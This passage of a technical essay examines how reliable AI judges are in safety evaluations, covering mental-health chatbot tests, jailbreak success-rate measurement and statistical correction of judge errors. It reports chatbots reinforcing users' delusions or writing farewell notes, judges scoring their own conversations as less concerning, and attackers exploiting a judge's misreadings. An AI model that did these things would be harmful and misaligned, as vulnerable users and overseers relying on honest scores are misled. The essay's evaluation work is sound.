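Raw agreement rises down the table because harmless cases are easy to agree on, while kappa falls almost to zero. Ordinary use is probably nearer the bottom row. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 1.2 million users a week showed signs of a suicide plan or intent. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), so that is roughly one user in a thousand, and the chatbot will not mishandle all of them. A judge's specificity might well be higher on everyday conversations, which contain less to misread, but an alpha of 0.81 from a crisis test doesn't show this, so someone would have to measure it separately.

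### Simulated patients who said too much or too little

The clinicians also rated the simulated users' realism on a five-point scale, with averages of 3.4 for presentation and 2.9 for communication. Bentley and colleagues left out the scores of one rater who had helped write the personas. Raters complained mainly of repetition, which the developers have since tried to reduce by giving the simulator a memory of its earlier statements.

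The simulated users often failed to follow their briefs. Clinicians' ratings of suicide risk matched the intended level 72% of the time, and when they didn't match, they were nearly always lower. Their ratings of how much the user disclosed matched only 37% of the time, about what guessing among three levels would give. Guarded users are important in this kind of test because a chatbot can easily miss a risk that someone barely mentions. The judge also seemed to agree less well with clinicians when users disclosed less, though the subgroups were small.

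Checking the judge against clinicians cannot reveal this fault, because both read the same transcript. Clinicians also may not be the right people to assess realism. Belli and colleagues point out that clinicians mostly know how people talk in therapy, and people tend to be more direct with chatbots.

### SIM-VAIL and its reviewers

VERA-MH deals only with suicide. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test, SIM-VAIL, built on Petri. SIM-VAIL covers depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. It pairs each condition with six things a user might want from a chatbot, such as agreement with a belief or permission for a risky act. Simulated users with each of the 30 resulting profiles talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total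 of 810 conversations of at most ten turns.

The researchers looked for replies that would be kind to most people but reinforce a particular user's illness. For example, when a person with OCD asks whether a doorknob was contaminated and the chatbot says that everything is fine, the person feels brief relief and learns to ask again. With a user who has psychosis, the equivalent mistake is to agree that the neighbours are watching.

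The chatbots' concerning behaviour was most common with simulated users who had psychosis or mania and least common with those who had OCD. It tended to increase as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores for concerning behaviour and Grok 4 the highest, and newer models were generally safer except in the Grok family. The study contains over 90,000 ratings of individual turns, but these cover only about 6,400 turns in 810 conversations. The simulated users deliberately pushed for bad answers. The University of Oxford, where some of the team work, warns against reading the results as estimates of how often such exchanges happen in ordinary use.

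*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, along with the reviewers' reports and the team's replies. The most basic objection was that the original submission had too little human validation. Its main human check compared the judge's scores for whole conversations with those of a psychiatrist on the team. The two agreed well, with an intraclass correlation (another relative of kappa) of 0.73. One reviewer found the conclusions unpersuasive without more human validation.

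In reply, the team recruited 27 doctors through Prolific, a site for finding research participants, and collected 491 ratings of 375 exchanges, each made up of one user message and the chatbot's answer. The doctors' scores correlated with the judge's at 0.49 and with one another's at 0.41. The doctors found the simulated messages fairly realistic, at 4.1 out of 5. The team concluded that the judge ranked replies at least as reliably as an independent clinician, and changed "clinically informed" to "clinically validated" throughout the paper.

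The conclusion is fair, but the standard is low. SIM-VAIL treats the doctors' 0.41 as a figure that suggests a ceiling on the judge's performance, but on the usual assumptions the ceiling is higher. Suppose each doctor's score is a view all the doctors share plus that doctor's own random noise. If two doctors correlate at 0.41, a judge whose scores matched the shared view exactly would correlate with a single doctor at √0.41, or 0.64. SIM-VAIL's judge reached 0.49, which implies a correlation of about 0.49 ÷ 0.64 = 0.77 with the shared view, so the judge can be better than a second doctor and still get a good deal wrong.

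The correlation of 0.49, like the one for Bloom's judge, does not measure whether the judge was consistently too strict or too lenient. The team also subtracted each doctor's average score before calculating it, so that strict and lenient doctors could be compared. The sample covered all ten levels of the judge's scores and so included plenty of obvious cases, which helps raise a correlation. The doctors were not chosen for psychiatric expertise. Six were general practitioners, most did not disclose a specialty, and none appears in the published list as a psychiatrist.

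Another reviewer doubted that the study had found any loops, because scores would also rise if the chatbot got worse over time whatever the user said. To test this, the team took 516 conversations that contained a seriously concerning reply and rewrote the user message just before it in a calmer form. The chatbot's new reply was much less concerning. They then restored the original message and replaced the chatbot's concerning reply with a safer one. The chatbot's next reply scored 0.68 points lower on the ten-point scale than in the original conversation, and its reply four turns after that was still 0.42 points lower.

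This is good evidence that a chatbot's behaviour depends on what has just been said, and it suggests that catching one bad reply early is worthwhile. It is less certain how a safer reply affects the user. The simulated user had instructions to keep pressing for its goal, and it pressed only slightly less after the safer reply. The team agrees that a proper test of how users respond needs more realistic simulators.

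The reviewers also asked about conversations that ended before ten turns, for which the team had carried the last score forward. Continuing those conversations raised the average concern score by only 0.23 points. Rewording the judge's instructions hardly changed its scores either.

A clinical reviewer asked whether a chatbot should fail for validating someone's feelings or reassuring them, since validation is a normal part of therapy for psychosis and most non-specialists would reassure a friend with OCD. The authors replied that some behaviours, such as enabling self-harm, are failures in any context, while reassurance becomes a problem when it is repeated or endorses a false belief. They also argued that a product available to millions of people around the clock should meet a higher standard than an untrained friend. That seems reasonable, but it is a decision about what to count as harm.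 The reported rates depend on that decision, which can't be settled with agreement statistics.

### Simulated users based on real ones

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a much larger evaluation on 31 August 2026. It tested 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026, and measured 14 behaviours. It simulated over 50,000 conversations, about 650 per variant, with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The conversations averaged 20 or more messages.

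Transluce's main advance was to make its simulated users behave more like real ones. It did this using anonymised patterns from OpenAI and Anthropic, which scanned their users' chats over a set period but did not share the conversations themselves, according to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*. This avoids part of the problem of recruiting people in crisis, but outsiders cannot check the patterns against the chats, and the companies that supplied them also made many of the models under test. The patterns also can't be used to measure how often the judge is wrong. Some other researchers start from the real transcripts of people who report having been harmed.

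OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce access to study how the programming interfaces that most evaluators test differ from the apps that most people use. SIM-VAIL's reviewers had raised this difference, since an app may remember earlier chats or add its own safety measures.

Transluce found that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis, but do worse when the danger is embedded in a task, such as a request for fiction about suicide or a farewell note. Helpful and harmful content increasingly appear in the same reply, so a chatbot may urge the user to seek support and then write the note. Such replies are harder to judge because a judge that gives one overall score has to decide how much the expression of concern should offset the note, and two careful judges could disagree. VERA-MH avoids this trade-off because it rates each dimension by its most serious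 fault. Transluce told Axios that it planned to make its tools open source by the end of 2026.

A chatbot's failure rate can differ greatly between tests and real use. Researchers, including staff of the company behind a mental-health chatbot, ran it on published test sets and examined more than 20,000 of its real conversations. It failed far more often on the suicide and self-harm test sets than in real use. The company has an interest in that finding, but one would expect it anyway, because test sets consist largely of difficult prompts and most real conversations involve no suicide risk. A low failure rate across all conversations therefore doesn't show that a chatbot handles the risky ones well. To show that, the comparison has to include only real conversations in which someone was at risk.

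### Panels of judges

Using several judges to offset the mistakes of one did not improve on the best single judge in a test of replies to users with psychosis. Researchers compared model judges with a human consensus on seven safety criteria. The best single judge reached a kappa of 0.75, and a panel that voted by majority reached 0.74.

One reason is that a panel gives weaker judges a vote. Another is that judges tend to make the same mistakes. If each of m judges has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r, then the variance of their average error is

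σ²(1 + (m − 1)r) ÷ m

With three judges and independent errors (r = 0), the panel removes two thirds of the variance. With r = 0.6, the variance is σ² × 2.2 ÷ 3, or 0.73σ², a reduction of only 27%. The typical error (the square root of the variance) falls by just 14%, while the judging bill triples. Ten judges would remove 36% of the variance, and no number of judges could remove more than 40%. The formula covers only errors that vary from transcript to transcript. If every judge is too lenient about chatbots that diagnose users, averaging their scores will not reduce that bias.

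Two results suggest that r is well above zero. On HealthBench, as described earlier, other judges repeated one judge's wrong verdicts about twice as often as the baseline. In the VERA-MH study, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with each other at 0.87, more than either agreed with the clinicians (0.81 and 0.82). If the two models had departed from the clinicians independently, they should have agreed with each other less than with the clinicians. However, the intervals overlap, and the models may sometimes have been right where both differed from the clinicians.

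SIM-VAIL's results suggest the same. Two judges from different companies, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, correlated at 0.90, which Weilnhammer and colleagues present as evidence of reliability. But if two judges each correlated at 0.77 with the doctors' common view and had independent errors, they would correlate with each other at only about 0.59 (0.77 squared). The comparison is rough because the 0.90 is for whole conversations, while the 0.77 comes from a different judge's scores for single exchanges. Still, a correlation as high as 0.90 could mean either that the judges shared many of their errors or that both were accurate.

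A judge may also favour its own output. At a reviewer's request, the SIM-VAIL team had four of the tested models rescore the conversations, including their own. On the ten-point scale, a model scored its own conversations an average of 0.9 points less concerning than the other three models did. The gap was 1.76 points for Grok 4, 1.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.32 for GPT-5 and 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

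The 0.9 average across all four judges is fairly good evidence of self-preference, provided each judge is about equally lenient with the other chatbots. Grok's figure alone doesn't prove favouritism, because a judge that was lenient with every chatbot would show the same gap. Averaging cancels out that general leniency, because each judge's scores count once in full when it rates itself and three times at one-third weight when it rates the others. The team found no general tendency to favour models from the same company, although it could compare only Anthropic and OpenAI. SIM-VAIL's main results did not rely on any model judging itself.

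Self-preference is harder to see in VERA-MH. When GPT-4o judged its own conversations, its agreement with the clinicians was 0.92, compared with 0.71 when it judged Gemini 3's. But the clinicians also agreed with one another most about GPT-4o, and the other judges showed a similar pattern, so GPT-4o's replies may have been easier to rate. Bentley and colleagues recommend pooling several judges as a precaution. Pooling dilutes the bias, but if one of three judges is the target itself and scores its own conversations 0.9 points too low, the average is still 0.3 points too low. Leaving the target out of the panel would remove this bias at no extra cost.

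Panels may be more useful for deciding which transcripts clinicians should read. When judges disagree, at least one of them is wrong or the case is hard, and either is a good reason for an expert to read the transcript. Clinicians should also read some transcripts on which all the judges agreed, because disagreement can't reveal an error that every judge makes.

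## Jailbreak tests: how judge errors change the reported success rate

A *jailbreak* is a way of presenting a request so that a model gives help it would normally refuse. Researchers who compare jailbreaks, or how well models resist them, usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that the judge counts as producing harmful output. The judges in the mental-health tests used a detailed rubric, and clinicians scored the same transcripts. Jailbreak tests often rely instead on one model's yes-or-no verdict on each reply, and the published rate is calculated directly from those verdicts.

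### How a test produces the rate

The tester starts with a list of harmful requests, applies an attack to each one, sends the result to the target, and has a judge decide whether the reply gives the help requested. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used list of 510 such requests and tested 18 attack methods against 33 models.

Large jailbreak tests produce too many replies for people to read. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models for the safety organisation FAR.AI. The first screening round alone ran 1,500 attack prompts on 40 requests and four models, producing 240,000 replies. At a minute each, a person would need 4,000 hours to read them. The team labelled 600 replies by hand to check the judge and relied on the judge for the rest.

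Early judges often just searched for standard refusal phrases and counted any reply without one as a success. Mazeika and colleagues found that this method agreed with people only 70% of the time, and that changing the length of the replies could shift the success rate by up to 30%. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a phrase-matching scorer that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. By the paper's estimate, such scorers catch about 90% of real successes and wrongly flag about 30% of harmless replies. At those rates, if 5% of attempts succeed, only about 14% of the flags would be correct.

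Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. HarmBench counts a reply as a success if the model clearly tried to do what was asked, even if any code it wrote doesn't run. Timm and colleagues require specific guidance that someone could act on. Either standard is defensible, but a judge that follows one will look inaccurate to people who label by the other.

A reported success rate can mislead even when the judge makes no errors, if some of the test requests aren't harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests and found that some were innocuous, such as a question about using adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten requests about political activities, there was only one that a model would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy by answering, yet the study that introduced the set reported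 success rates above 80% in that category.

### Four judges, one set of replies

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) had four judges score the same 596 replies from HarmBench. Three people had labelled each reply, and Gao took the majority label as the truth. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier, a 13-billion-parameter model trained for this task. The other three were small general-purpose models given a short rubric.

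Precision and recall are enough to work out how far each judge's success rate is from the true one. Both count the correct flags, precision as a share of all flags and recall as a share of all harmful replies, so the correct flags cancel in the ratio:

reported rate ÷ true rate = recall ÷ precision

Gao's figures imply that about 270 of the 596 replies were harmful, a true rate of 45%.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Recall ÷ precision | Rate it would report |
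|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 1.17 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 0.80 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.19 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.07 | 3% |

The classifier overstates the success rate by about 17%, while the worst judge gives a rate less than a tenth of the true one. For the same replies from the same model, a paper using the worst judge could report that the model resists 97% of attacks, while a paper using the classifier could report that it fails more than half the time. Precision alone would not reveal this error, since the worst judge has higher precision than the classifier.

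These figures probably understate how well general models can do, because Gao did not tune the rubric and the largest of the three models has only 7 billion parameters. The classifier may look better than it is, because the HarmBench team tracked its accuracy on this validation set while building it.

The 17% also applies only to this set, where nearly half of the replies were harmful. The classifier wrongly flagged about 52 of the 326 harmless replies, or 16%. If it had the same recall and false alarm rate on a target that produced harmful replies in only 5% of attempts, the measured success rate would be 20%, four times the true rate.

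Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. This works well for the classifier, lowering its rate from 53% to 44%, close to the true 45%. For Phi-3.5-mini it makes the estimate worse, lowering it from 36% to 29%. Phi's false alarms had partly offset the harmful replies it missed, and the correction removes only the false alarms. Gao acknowledges that the method doesn't fix low recall. Dividing by recall as well would fix it, but only if the tester has measured both precision and recall on human-labelled replies like those in the test.

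Gao also found that people can deliberately mislead both kinds of judge, so a judge that is accurate on ordinary replies may still be wrong when someone is trying to get a particular result.

### New attacks and new targets

The HarmBench classifier did much worse on a different set of replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, on 100 HarmBench requests. It used five attack methods, the simplest being a direct request. An automatic judge, StrongREJECT, scored every reply, and people then labelled only those it had flagged. The team labelled 2,370 replies, and Labelbox workers who had passed a ten-question quiz labelled another 4,272. They rated each reply from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. The team reviewed 90 assignments and agreed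 with 95% of the verdicts.

Only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies were harmful, which gives StrongREJECT a precision of 22%. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round, but the counts are clear.)

The team then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these replies. Half the replies for each combination of attack and target were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The HarmBench classifier had judged 90% of the replies correctly in Gao's study, but in this test, on replies to plain requests, it judged about 45% correctly for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma-27B. Accuracy also varied with the type of attack and the subject of the request. Changing the threshold didn't help. When another judge, JailJudge, scored Llama's replies, the chance that it rated a random harmful reply above a random harmless one was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, where 0.5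 is equivalent to guessing.

The "coin flip" in the title describes the judges' accuracy only on hard cases. The labelled replies exclude those StrongREJECT didn't flag, most of which were probably plain refusals that any judge would get right. Suppose such refusals make up 90% of a test, and a judge is right about 99% of them and 55% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is then about 95%, but nearly all of its flags come from the other 10% of replies, so the reported success rate depends mostly on its 55% accuracy there. The selection may also have made the other judges look worse than they would on borderline replies in general, because these replies had already misled a similar judge. And since nobody labelled the replies StrongREJECT didn't flag, the study can't show how many real jailbreaks StrongREJECT missed.

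A judge can pass its validation and still fail like this because it may rely on surface signs of harm. In a typical validation set, harmful replies contain confident lists of steps and alarming vocabulary, while harmless ones open with an apology, so a judge that relies on those signs will score well. Attacks make the signs unreliable. A small model under attack may produce garbled text, answer a different question, or use all the right terms without saying anything usable. A new target may also refuse in a style that the validation set didn't include. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often marked a distinctive safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made such mistakes with other models.

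Errors that differ between targets are especially bad for comparisons, even when the judge is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, exactly half of all attempts succeed against each of two models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. For the first model, it catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of harmless replies, so the reported success rate is 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. The choice of judge can even reverse a ranking. In one set of published results, the success rate was 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge. *MultiBreak* (2026), a set of multi-turn jailbreak tests, found that two newer judges differed by about 30% in the success rates they gave for each of two targets.

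Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting more than one flagged reply for each request before concluding that an attack worked. At a precision of 22%, about one flag in five is correct, but the chance that at least one of ten is correct would be 91% if the judge's mistakes were independent. They also recommend correcting for precision, as Gao does, and they publish two sets of test material. *JudgeStressTest* contains 971 replies that most judges get wrong, which can help people build better judges. *ReliableBench* keeps only the 41 requests on which judges did best, which raises their average accuracy to 70%, still a low figure. Leaving out requests that are hard to judge can also make a model look safer than it is, for example if the tester drops subtle propaganda and the model is weak in that area.

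### Judges on current models

The targets in the coin-flip study were small by current standards, and the judges were mostly older classifiers. Timm and colleagues tested a newer judge design in July 2026. GPT-5.4-mini scored each reply separately for compliance, relevance and the amount of harmful content, and a reply counted as a jailbreak only if all three scores passed a threshold. The judge agreed with human labels on 89% of 600 attempts. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless replies and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. The published figures imply a precision of about 96%, so this judge mostly undercounts jailbreaks, unlike StrongREJECT.

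How the team checked the judge affects how far those numbers apply elsewhere. They re-examined every case in which the judge and the label disagreed but none in which they agreed, so the review could only raise the agreement. For the two weaker models, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they sampled about equal numbers of flagged and unflagged attempts. This is a good way to measure precision, but it makes the measured miss rate depend on that ratio. If unflagged attempts were more common in the full test than in the sample, the judge missed more than 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

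Judges do better when success is a visible event. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) tests attacks on AI agents, and its judges check the record of what the agent did for a specific effect. Merely reading malicious content doesn't count, which removes much of the ambiguity. People who reviewed a sample agreed with 94% of one judge's verdicts and 98% of another's, and every error they found was a failed attack marked as a success. Judging whether a written answer is harmful is harder. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) tested ordinary model judges on human-labelled replies, of which 21% were real jailbreaks. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.07 to 0.58 across models. The paper's proposed method scored 0.61 to 0.69.

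### Scores at every round

A yes-or-no verdict on a whole conversation also doesn't show when or how the target complied. In *ADVERSA*, by Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues, an attacker model pursued five harmful goals against each of three targets (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2) for up to ten rounds. The same three models then scored every reply from 1 (hard refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A reply counted as a jailbreak if its median score was 4 or more.

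Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, three in the first round and one in the second. In the others, scores varied at first but settled at 1 or 2 by the later rounds, so the targets became more resistant as the conversations went on. This was a pilot, with one conversation for each pair of goal and target. The 95% interval for the jailbreak rate runs from about 11% to 52%, and the researchers don't claim that any of the patterns generalise.

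The judges often disagreed. Claude and GPT-5.2 gave identical scores in 60% of rounds, Gemini and GPT-5.2 in 52%, and Claude and Gemini in 41%. About 85% of all scores were 1 or 2, and two judges picking at random from the overall mix of scores would match about 38% of the time, so 41% is barely better than chance. Yet all three judges agreed on each of the four jailbreaks. Most of the disagreement was over whether a refusal was "hard" or "soft", which doesn't affect the success rate. The count of clear successes may therefore be fairly reliable despite low agreement on the five-point scale, but four cases are too few to establish that.

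Disagreement matters more near the threshold. In a longer version of the paper, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) reports that individual judges would have produced some false successes and false failures that the median prevented. One version says the judges saw the whole conversation, while the other says they saw only the current reply. This difference could affect their judgments when a harmful answer is spread across several replies.

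The attacker was also unreliable. It refused to attack on three occasions, all against Gemini, and each refusal used up a round. In earlier trials of 30 rounds, it gradually drifted from its goal and began thanking the target for its "thoughtful insights". A judge would correctly score the target's answers to such messages as harmless, so the target would look more robust than it was.

### Searching until the judge says yes

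Scoring every round gives the judge up to ten chances to raise a false alarm in one conversation. Many jailbreak methods make far more attempts and count a request as a success if any attempt works. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method, which had 392 tries at each request, and 31% for a rival that had one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better. The researchers also sent one model a set of unaltered requests 50 times each and recorded at least one success for 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, although with a different judge.

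False alarms accumulate in the same way, as they do across the branches of a Petri audit. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless replies, and an attacker makes k independent tries, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − (1 − f)^k

| Tries per request | Judge wrongly flags 1% | Judge wrongly flags 0.1% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
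| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% |

The same target and judge can produce very different success rates depending on how the tester counts successes. Suppose the target never gives in to any of 200 requests, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies. A tester who collects 100 replies to each request and reports the share flagged will get about 200 flags from 20,000 replies, a success rate of 1%. A tester who tries each request up to 100 times, and counts it as a success as soon as one reply is flagged, will report success on about 127 of the 200 requests, or 63%.

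The 63% figure depends on the judge's mistakes falling evenly across the requests. If the judge misread every reply to two of the requests and none to the others, extra tries would change nothing and the search would also report 1%. With a real judge, the reported rate would probably be between the two. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns against counting the steps of an adaptive attack as independent trials, which is the same mistake as counting repeats of one scenario as separate results.

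An attacker that sees the judge's scores keeps whatever raised the score last time, but a reply can score higher either because it is more harmful or because it contains something that this judge misreads. If the target rarely produces harmful replies, the second kind of reply may be much easier to find. Schwinn and colleagues saw signs of this. People did not rate the replies as more harmful as attacks went through more rounds of optimisation. JailJudge scored 0.64 on Llama's replies to an attack that used no judge, and 0.48 on its replies to a version of the same attack that learned from a judge's verdicts. The first finding is weaker than it looks, because all the labelled replies, including those from the start of an attack, had passed StrongREJECT's filter.

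In one of the team's comparisons, the method that relied most on repetition, with up to 10,000 tries per request, had the highest reported success rate but the lowest rate after the team corrected for precision.

Testers can reduce this effect by keeping the final judge out of the search. In ADVERSA, the attacker never saw the scores. HarmBench forbids attackers to optimise against its main classifier and supplies a second one for the search. The separation is only partial, because the second classifier also misjudged 26 of the 41 validation cases that the main classifier got wrong.

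Rechecking each success is more direct, and it costs little because there are so few. In the example above, reading 127 flagged replies at ten minutes each would take 21 hours and cost about $420 at $20 an hour. Reading all 20,000 would take more than 3,300 hours. Using a second judge is cheaper. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, and its errors were independent of the first judge's, only one or two of the 127 false successes would remain. If it repeated the first judge's mistakes 56% of the time, as other judges did on HealthBench, about 71 would remain. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) sends every flagged success to five other models and keeps it only if four agree. An earlier version of that study used three models, but one of them confirmed at least 99% of the successes it checked, so it hardly filtered anything out.

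Timm and colleagues recheck differently, by trying each promising attack prompt on new requests. To count as a "universal" jailbreak, a prompt has to work on at least four of eight requests in one subject, then on half of 24 others, and finally on 75% of the full set of 72. With a false alarm rate of 2.3% and independent errors, a useless prompt would pass the first screen about twice in 100,000 attempts. Missed jailbreaks are the bigger worry here. If the judge missed 23.6% of successes on every prompt, a prompt that really worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% on average, below the 75% needed to pass the last stage. The misses probably cluster on certain prompts, since 385 of the 500 prompts an expert had assembled still passed against Grok 4.5.

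Rechecking only the flagged replies doesn't find the jailbreaks that the judge missed. It can also leave the success rate too low if the attacker stopped at a reply that the judge wrongly counted as a success. If a reviewer rejects that reply, the attacker has to resume from there, because one of the remaining tries might have succeeded.

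## Correcting the judge's count with a human-labelled sample

Rechecking flagged transcripts removes false alarms one at a time. A tester who knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake can instead correct the published rate. In work first posted in November 2025, Lee and colleagues proposed that testers do this routinely. People label a sample of transcripts, called the *calibration set*, and the tester measures the judge's sensitivity and specificity on it. The tester then uses both measures to correct the rate and publishes the result with an interval.

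### Solving for the true rate

The observed-rate formula from the one-million-conversation example rearranges to

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The first term is the rate the judge would report for a target that never fails. Subtracting it and dividing by the bracket gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

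In the example, the judge had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and it flagged 1.089% of conversations. The correction gives 0.00089 ÷ 0.89 = 0.001, which is the true rate of 0.1%.

Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) introduced the method for medical surveys, where the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues apply it in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* to a survey in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given negative results for 31 of 32 uninfected people. The correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes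 from measuring specificity on only 32 people.

Lee and colleagues use the same variance formula for model judges:

SE² = [observed × (1 − observed)/n + (1 − true)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + true² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Here n is the number of test conversations, m₀ is the number of labelled harmless transcripts, and m₁ is the number of labelled failures. Running more test conversations shrinks only the first term.

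### 500 labels against a million conversations

Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1% and the judge's true specificity is 99%. If the developer measures specificity on 500 harmless transcripts, the standard error is √(0.99 × 0.01/500), or about 0.45 percentage points, so measurements of 98.5% and 99.5% would both be ordinary. A measurement of 98.5% would give a corrected failure rate below zero, which the developer would report as zero, while 99.5% would give a corrected rate of 0.66%.

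On average, the judge wrongly flags five of the 500 harmless transcripts, and each additional false alarm lowers the corrected rate by 0.22 points. Six or more false alarms make the estimate negative, which happens in nearly 40% of samples. Edwards and colleagues explain that a negative estimate means the numbers are incompatible. With six false alarms, for example, a judge that flags 1.2% of harmless transcripts could not have flagged only 1.09% of all transcripts, whatever the true failure rate.

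The interval from Lee and colleagues at least reflects the developer's uncertainty. It adds one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error to the labels of each kind, which makes it more reliable in small samples, and it limits the result to between 0 and 100%. If the developer also has 100 labelled failures, of which the judge caught 90, the interval runs from 0 to about 0.94%. The uncorrected interval, 1.07% to 1.11%, was far narrower and did not contain the true rate. The million conversations alone would contribute a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, while the 500 labels alone would contribute 0.50.

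Reducing the standard error on specificity to 0.05 percentage points would take about 40,000 labels. At ten minutes per label and $20 an hour, they would cost about $132,000. Even then, the 95% interval for the corrected rate would still just reach zero.

The correction works much better when failures are common. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 test items and 200 labels. They ran 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true rates. Their corrected 95% interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected interval almost never contained it, except at a few rates. They also estimated how often people preferred each of six chatbots' answers in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models. The correction reduced the bias for all six, but the intervals were still 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

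### Which transcripts to label

A tester with a fixed number of labels has to divide them between harmless transcripts and real failures. Lee and colleagues start with about ten of each to get rough error rates, then choose

m₀ ÷ m₁ ≈ (1/observed rate − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) ÷ (1 − sensitivity)]

In the example, the rule gives 29 harmless transcripts for every failure. It uses the observed failure rate in place of the true one, which works when the judge is accurate and failures are common. Here the observed rate is eleven times too high, and minimising the variance with the true rate gives a ratio of about 330 to 1. With either ratio, nearly all the labels should go to harmless transcripts.

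The few failures are hard to collect, because people would have to read about 1,000 random transcripts to find one. The developer could take them from incident reports or human testers, but the measured sensitivity will only apply if those failures resemble the ones in the test. Taking them from the judge's own flags would make its measured sensitivity 100%, because it flagged every one.

If people are available to label transcripts, they could label a random sample of the test instead of using the judge. Lee and colleagues work out when that is better, assuming that judged conversations cost almost nothing. Using a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% is better than using the labels alone only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. By the same condition, the judge in the example is better only when the true rate is between 1.4% and 88%.

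At a failure rate of 0.1%, the corrected judge is less precise than a count of failures in 500 random transcripts. The count has a standard error of 0.14 percentage points, less than a third of the corrected judge's. It is still a poor measurement, because about 61% of such samples would contain no failures, and finding none is compatible with any rate up to about 0.6%.

None of the judges that Lee and colleagues tried on Chatbot Arena met the standard, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the much cheaper GPT-4.1-mini met it.

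### Labelling the flagged transcripts

Those 500 labels would give a much more precise estimate if people labelled transcripts the judge flagged. Of the 10,890 flagged transcripts, 900 are real failures, so the sample would put the judge's precision at about 8%, with a standard error of 1.2 points. Multiplying that by the share of transcripts flagged gives a rate of 0.090% for failures the judge caught, with a standard error of 0.013 points. This is nearly 40 times as precise as using the labels to correct for specificity.

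The two methods differ so much because false alarms occur only among flagged transcripts, and one method samples only those. In the specificity sample, 495 of the 500 labels go to transcripts that the judge got right. But precision depends on the base rate, so the developer can't reuse the precision estimate for another target or mix of scenarios.

This method also does not reveal the 100 failures the judge missed. If people read 500 unflagged transcripts, they would find 0.05 of them on average. Finding none would rule out only more than about 5,900 missed failures in the million, a limit more than six times the 900 failures the judge caught. The developer can correct for the misses by dividing the rate by the judge's sensitivity, which raises it from 0.090% to 0.1%, but measuring sensitivity again requires a good collection of known failures. Without one, the developer can only claim a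 rate of *detected* failures.

### One calibration set for two models

A calibration set costs money, so a tester will be tempted to measure the judge once and apply the result to every target. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined what happens when the judge's error rates differ between targets. Fiedler summarises a judge's quality as

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

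which is the divisor in the correction. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that flags failures and harmless replies equally often has a J of 0. ΔJ is the difference between the judge's J on one target and its J on another.

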